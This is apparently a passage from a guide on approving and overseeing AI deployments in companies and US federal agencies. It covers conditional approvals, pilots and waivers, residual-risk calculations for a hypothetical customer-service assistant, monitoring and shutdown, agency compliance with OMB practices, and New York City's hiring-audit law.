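| Purchasing | The vendor's terms and documentation | May the buyer test the product, and will the vendor announce updates? |
| Model validation in a bank | Accuracy, data quality and known limitations | What do staff and customers do with the output? |

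The OECD advises companies to check how their IT, security, purchasing and software development processes will work with AI due diligence. Changing an existing form may be enough. GAO has recommended guidance that would add AI-specific considerations to privacy impact assessments, according to ExecutiveGov, a government contracting news site.

Running the approvals in parallel saves time. Suppose privacy takes 10 working days, security 15, model validation 20 and the AI review 10. One after another, they take 55 days. If all four start together from one shared record, they take 20, or 22 with two days for the signer at the end. Purchasing is the exception, because the buyer has to settle its testing rights before signing the contract. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) urges agencies to collect lessons from earlier AI purchases and apply them to later ones. A buyer could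 start by listing vendor promises that turned out to be false.

### Approve, add conditions, run a pilot or refuse

The signer has more choices than yes and no.

| Decision | When it makes sense | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approve | The evidence meets the pass marks and the residual risk is acceptable | The refund assistant may answer questions about delivery |
| Approve with conditions | One identifiable part falls short | It may answer in English, while messages in Polish go to a clerk |
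| Limited pilot | Only real use can supply the missing evidence | It may answer 2,000 customers over six weeks |
| Refuse | The law forbids the use, or no affordable safeguard makes it acceptable | It may not decide which customers are lying |

A condition should name a result, a person, a deadline and a consequence. For example, the support manager keeps the Polish version off until its error rate on 1,000 messages is below 2%, and the team drops that version if this hasn't happened by June 1. "Improve accuracy in Polish" has none of these elements. If a condition protects people from serious harm, the team has to meet it before launch, because a manager will find it much harder to switch off a product over an overdue condition once the product is earning money.

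Some refusals can be automatic. Microsoft's rules for deploying other companies' AI applications prohibit uses in its "restricted" categories. Microsoft also promises to pause developing and deploying an advanced model if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently reduce. This promise appears in its entry in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, which publishes companies' descriptions of their own practices.

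Pilots are useful, but exemptions for them are easy to abuse. OMB exempts federal pilots from its minimum practices only if they are limited in scale and duration, but it sets no maximum number of people or weeks. An agency could call a tool a pilot for two years while it affects thousands of applicants. The organisation should set both limits before the pilot starts and have the software stop when it reaches either one. The team would then need full approval to continue.

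A waiver lets an agency skip a requirement for a system that is already past the pilot stage. Only the chief AI officer can grant one, and the officer can't delegate that power. The officer must base the waiver on a written risk assessment of the particular system and context, may revoke it at any time, and must reconsider it if conditions change significantly. The National Archives allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to National Law Review. A private company can copy these rules so that a launch deadline alone never justifies skipping a test.

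### A decision with numbers

Suppose a broadband company's assistant would send 100,000 replies a month, and tests show that 0.5% of them, or 500, would harm a customer. A content filter stops 60% of these, which leaves 200. Reviewers then read every remaining reply before it goes out. In a separate test on a mixture of harmful replies, they caught half. The team multiplies the two miss rates and reports a residual risk of 500 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 100 harmful replies a month.

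This is correct only if the reviewers are as good at spotting the errors that pass the filter as they are at spotting the rest. Often they won't be. An insult is easy for both the filter and a person to recognise, while a plausible but wrong cancellation fee can get past both. The test results could look like this:

| | Harmful replies | Reviewers would catch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filter stops them | 300 | 210 (70%) |
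| Filter misses them | 200 | 40 (20%) |
| Total | 500 | 250 (50%) |

The reviewers really do catch half of all harmful replies, but 210 of their 250 catches are replies that the filter would have stopped anyway. Of the 200 that reach them, they catch only 40, so 160 customers a month get a harmful reply. The right calculation is:

harm remaining = replies × harm rate × filter's miss rate × reviewers' miss rate on replies that passed the filter

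With these numbers, that is 100,000 × 0.005 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 160. If the signer knew only that the filter catches 60% and the reviewers 50%, the answer could be anywhere from 0 to 200. It would be 0 if the reviewers caught all 200 replies that the filter missed, and 200 if they caught only replies that the filter also caught.

Safeguards can also fail together. If the filter and the reviewers check replies against the same outdated price list, both will approve the wrong fee. Reviewers may also read less carefully because they know a filter has already checked the text. The team should therefore test the safeguards in sequence, running harmful replies through the filter and giving reviewers only the ones that get through, mixed with ordinary replies.

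The signer also has to consider what the review costs. Reviewing about 99,700 replies a month at 30 seconds each takes roughly 830 hours. At $30 an hour, that costs about $25,000 to prevent 40 harmful replies, or more than $600 for each one. If the reviewers also wrongly change one good reply in a thousand, they will spoil about 100. It would probably be better for them to check only replies about fees and contracts, where the filter is weak, and to spend some of the savings on fixing the price list.

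Whether the remaining 160 harmful replies a month are acceptable depends on how many the company would send without the assistant, and how serious they would be. Suppose the company's clerks currently send 300 a month on the same volume. Suppose also that 150 of the assistant's 160 quote a wrong fee, which the company can refund, and the other 10 wrongly tell customers that their emergency alarm will work during a power cut. If the clerks make the alarm mistake only once a month, the assistant reduces the number of harmful replies but makes the most dangerous error ten times as common.

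In this case the signer should approve the assistant for billing questions and require that every question about alarms go to a clerk. The company could promise a refund to anyone who relied on a wrong fee, and check a random sample of old replies to find customers who haven't complained. The OECD recommends setting thresholds for risk tolerance as a matter of policy. If the company writes down its limit before the tests, the signer can't raise it to fit the result.

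The risk acceptance should record both the 500 harmful replies without safeguards and the 160 with them. If the filter breaks, the person on duty can see from the first number how much harm to expect. Burugupalli and colleagues also assess risk before and after controls, and they treat human review as a control that needs its own validation.

### When an approval lapses

An approval depends on the evidence behind it, so it should end when the product or its use changes so much that the evidence no longer applies. This can happen without any change to the software, for example if the company tests an assistant only with households and then lets business customers use it.

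| Change | Why the old evidence may fail | What to do before continuing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The vendor updates the model | It may make new mistakes that the filter doesn't recognise | Rerun the tests on the assistant and its safeguards |
| New group of users | The test set lacks their questions | Test on their messages and check the notices |
| New tool or more autonomy | A wrong answer becomes a wrong payment | Assign a new risk level and get a new signature |
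| A safeguard performs worse than promised | The residual risk is higher than the signer accepted | Recalculate it, and restrict the product in the meantime |
| A serious incident | The assessment missed a harm or underestimated it | Stop the affected function and investigate |

The OECD also lists entry into a new country, restructuring and major legal changes as reasons to reassess. Loss of staff should be another. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that a US Agriculture Department IT official said in October 2026 that staff cuts had made it "untenable" to keep a human in the loop. Suppose the broadband company needs seven reviewers to give each reply 30 seconds, and three of them leave. The other four have about 17 seconds per reply, and the catch rate from the test no longer applies. The approval should state the minimum number of reviewers,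 so that a cut in the customer service budget also triggers a decision about the assistant.

Repeating the full review for every vendor update would be impractical. The signer can approve some changes in advance, such as model updates that keep standard test results within agreed limits. If the error rate was 0.5% and the limit is 0.6%, an update with an error rate of 0.55% can go live with a short entry in the record, while one with a rate of 0.8% needs the signer's approval. This only works if the company knows about the update, so the contract should require the vendor to give notice or let the company stay on the old version until it has finished testing.

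Gradual changes, such as rising prices, customer questions about new products and shortcuts taken by staff, may not trigger a new review. An expiry date on the approval requires one anyway. New York City's law on automated hiring tools sets such a limit by barring employers from using a covered tool if its last bias audit is more than a year old. OMB requires agencies to schedule periodic reassessments but lets them choose the interval. A year is a reasonable default for a product with few changes, and three months would suit an agent that recently gained the power to make payments.

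### Monitoring and the power to switch off

OMB wants monitoring of high-impact AI to detect unforeseen circumstances and changes to the system, its context or its data. Besides a dashboard, this requires someone to decide in advance which numbers call for action.

Suppose the broadband company accepted 160 harmful replies in 100,000, or 0.16%, and checks a random 2,500 replies a month. It should find about four harmful replies a month, though six or seven could easily be chance. If it raises an alert at nine, it will have a false alert in only about 2% of months, but if the true rate doubles, it has just a 41% chance of noticing in the first month. If it checks 10,000 replies and raises an alert at 25, the false alert rate stays about the same and the chance of noticing rises to 91%. The signer should know which sample size the company is paying for. Dangerous errors need a different rule,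 such as stopping all answers about alarms after a single confirmed mistake.

The records can be incomplete. Outside researchers found that attackers could use Microsoft's Copilot to open files without leaving the usual trace in customers' audit logs. Microsoft could check for harm to customers only because a separate logging system had captured the activity. It analysed more than 90 million entries and found no evidence of any.

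Any trained person on duty should be able to stop the assistant without first finding the signer. An unnecessary hour offline costs some money and annoys some customers, while waiting until Monday could leave people without a working alarm. Restarting the assistant after a serious incident should need the signer's approval.

The company also needs a way to handle the work if it switches the assistant off. If each of the 100,000 monthly replies would take a clerk four minutes, replacing the assistant would take about 6,700 hours a month, or 56 clerks at 120 hours each. A company that has dismissed its clerks will be reluctant to switch the assistant off. It could instead keep the previous version ready, switch off only the risky topics, or hire temporary staff to answer urgent messages while the rest wait. The OECD advises companies to plan for failures and for retiring systems without creating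 new risks. OMB requires agencies to have a plan to discontinue high-impact AI that performs below an appropriate level, and to stop using it if they can't properly reduce the risk.

### Federal agencies after the April deadline

For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, the news site FedScoop asked 28 agencies whether they had met the April 3, 2026 deadline for OMB's minimum practices.

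The Department of Veterans Affairs had the most to do of the agencies that replied. It filled in all nine compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, including software that helps doctors review colonoscopies, and moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them. The Labor Department said it had paused or ended every use that fell short. These actions suggest that the deadline had an effect, although a completed field doesn't show that the test behind it was adequate.

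Other agencies were late. NASA told reporters that its single high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished and the monitoring rules were still being developed. The State Department listed no appeal process for its two remaining high-impact uses. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had neither posted an updated inventory nor answered questions. The missing information covers some of the government's most sensitive uses, including Homeland Security's use of AI to identify people from photos that agents take in the field.

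Agencies removed several uses from the high-impact category instead of meeting its requirements. The Environmental Protection Agency reclassified a records management system, and the Energy Department reclassified two uses at a national laboratory, Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365. These decisions may be right, because an office assistant often isn't a principal basis for any decision about a person. But reclassification is also the easiest way to comply. According to AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026), a rebuilt version of the government's data for 2025, agencies listed 445 systems as high-impact and another 110, about a fifth of the combined total, as presumed high-impact but not actually so.

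That share may grow. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, said that AI uses supporting the evaluation of applicants probably fall outside the high-impact category (FedScoop, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*, 2026). This may conflict with OMB's presumption about pre-employment screening, depending on how agencies interpret "supporting". An outside reader should pay more attention to the written reasons for these reclassifications than to the number of completed assessments.

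Agencies have hardly used waivers. FedScoop found one at the Energy Department, where the chief AI officer had waived the independent review of a document search tool even though the department didn't classify it as high-impact. The small number of waivers could mean that agencies are meeting the requirements. It could also mean that they find it easier to reclassify a system or leave a field empty.

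All of this evidence depends on the annual inventories and accompanying waiver information that OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires. The Small Business Administration published no inventory from 2021 to 2024 and released its first in March 2026, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. Local governments have similar problems. New York City relies on its agencies to report their own AI tools, an arrangement that state auditors examined in 2026 (Route Fifty, *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance*, 2026). The city replied that its latest annual report documented a record number of tools. A rising count may reflect better reporting, more use of AI or both.

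### New York City's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers, including private companies, from using certain automated hiring tools unless the tool has been independently audited for bias in the past year and they have published a summary of the audit and notified candidates. Several years of evidence on the law are now available.

The audit compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If 50 of 100 men advance and 40 of 100 women do, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. US agencies traditionally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but this is a rule of thumb, not the legal standard.

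For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for these documents and found 116 audits, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use applicant tracking software. Much of that software may fall outside the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Like the missing notices mentioned earlier, the low count therefore doesn't show how many employers are breaking the law.

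The published audits also had serious gaps, above all missing data on applicants' sex and race. If 500 of 1,000 men and 420 of 1,000 women advance, for example, the ratio is 0.84. But if another 200 applicants didn't state their sex, and all of them were women, 50 of whom advanced, the true ratio would be 0.78. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often hide a ratio below 0.8.

The law sets no pass mark for the audit. Under this law, an employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.5 can publish the result and keep using the tool, though ordinary discrimination law still applies. The audit gives the public some information, but it prevents the tool's use only if someone inside the company is prepared to refuse approval.

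Enforcement was weak as well. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's commentary, summarises an audit by the New York State Comptroller. The city department in charge had examined 32 companies' published bias audits and found one problem, but the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same documents. The department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. When the auditors phoned the city's hotline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department.

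The department has since agreed to most of the recommendations, including better routing of complaints and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. Penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day could add up quickly, but only if an inspector recognises a violation. A company could use the same kind of comparison to check its own approval process. Having a second person recheck 32 approved assessments takes a few weeks and would show whether the first reviewer was reading them.

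### Delay and rubber-stamping

Product teams often complain that approvals take too long. Officials at 10 of 12 federal agencies told GAO that existing policies, such as those on data privacy, could be an obstacle to adopting generative AI. Small organisations have a harder time because they have fewer specialists. The Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, warns that well-funded agencies may build good safeguards while others struggle, including some whose tools most affect poor or marginalised people.

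Delaying a launch can itself harm people. If the broadband company's assistant would cut harmful replies from 300 a month to 160, a two-month delay means 280 more harmful replies. But without safeguards the same assistant would produce 500 a month, so launching it two months early would add 400. These numbers support a fast review over no review, with parallel approvals and a deadline for each adviser. When an adviser misses the deadline, the file should go to the signer with the missing advice marked, because treating silence as consent would reward advisers for ignoring difficult cases.

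Smaller organisations can also reuse others' work. OMB tells agencies to share code and reuse assessments of AI performance. An agency that buys a translation tool another agency has already assessed could start from those results and test the tool only on its own languages and documents.

Agencies had enough time to prepare for the April deadline. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology pointed out to FedScoop that agencies had been working on similar requirements since March 2024. A shortage of staff better explains some of the delays, but it is also a reason to deploy fewer high-impact systems until somebody can check them.

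The opposite complaint is that reviewers approve everything, and one reason is financial pressure. *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026) reports that cloud companies pay the "independent" assessors the federal government relies on to check the security of their services. An assessor who fails a client may lose the next contract. Inside a company the pressure is usually social, because the reviewer works with the people whose launch is at stake.

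Teams drop or repair weak proposals when they expect a serious review, so a low refusal rate doesn't prove that reviewers approve products without scrutiny. What happens after approval is more informative. Suppose a company approved 50 products last year and later had to restrict or withdraw eight. If six of the eight failed because of something already visible in the test results, the reviewers or the person who signed the approval missed it. If all eight failed after a vendor's update, the review before launch may have been fine, and the company needs to look at its monitoring.

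The company can also test the process by submitting an old assessment after removing the results for one language or swapping two error rates. If the reviewer, the three specialists and the signer all miss the change, adding a sixth signature won't help, but having fewer and shorter files might, as might requiring the signer to explain the main remaining risk in their own words before approving.
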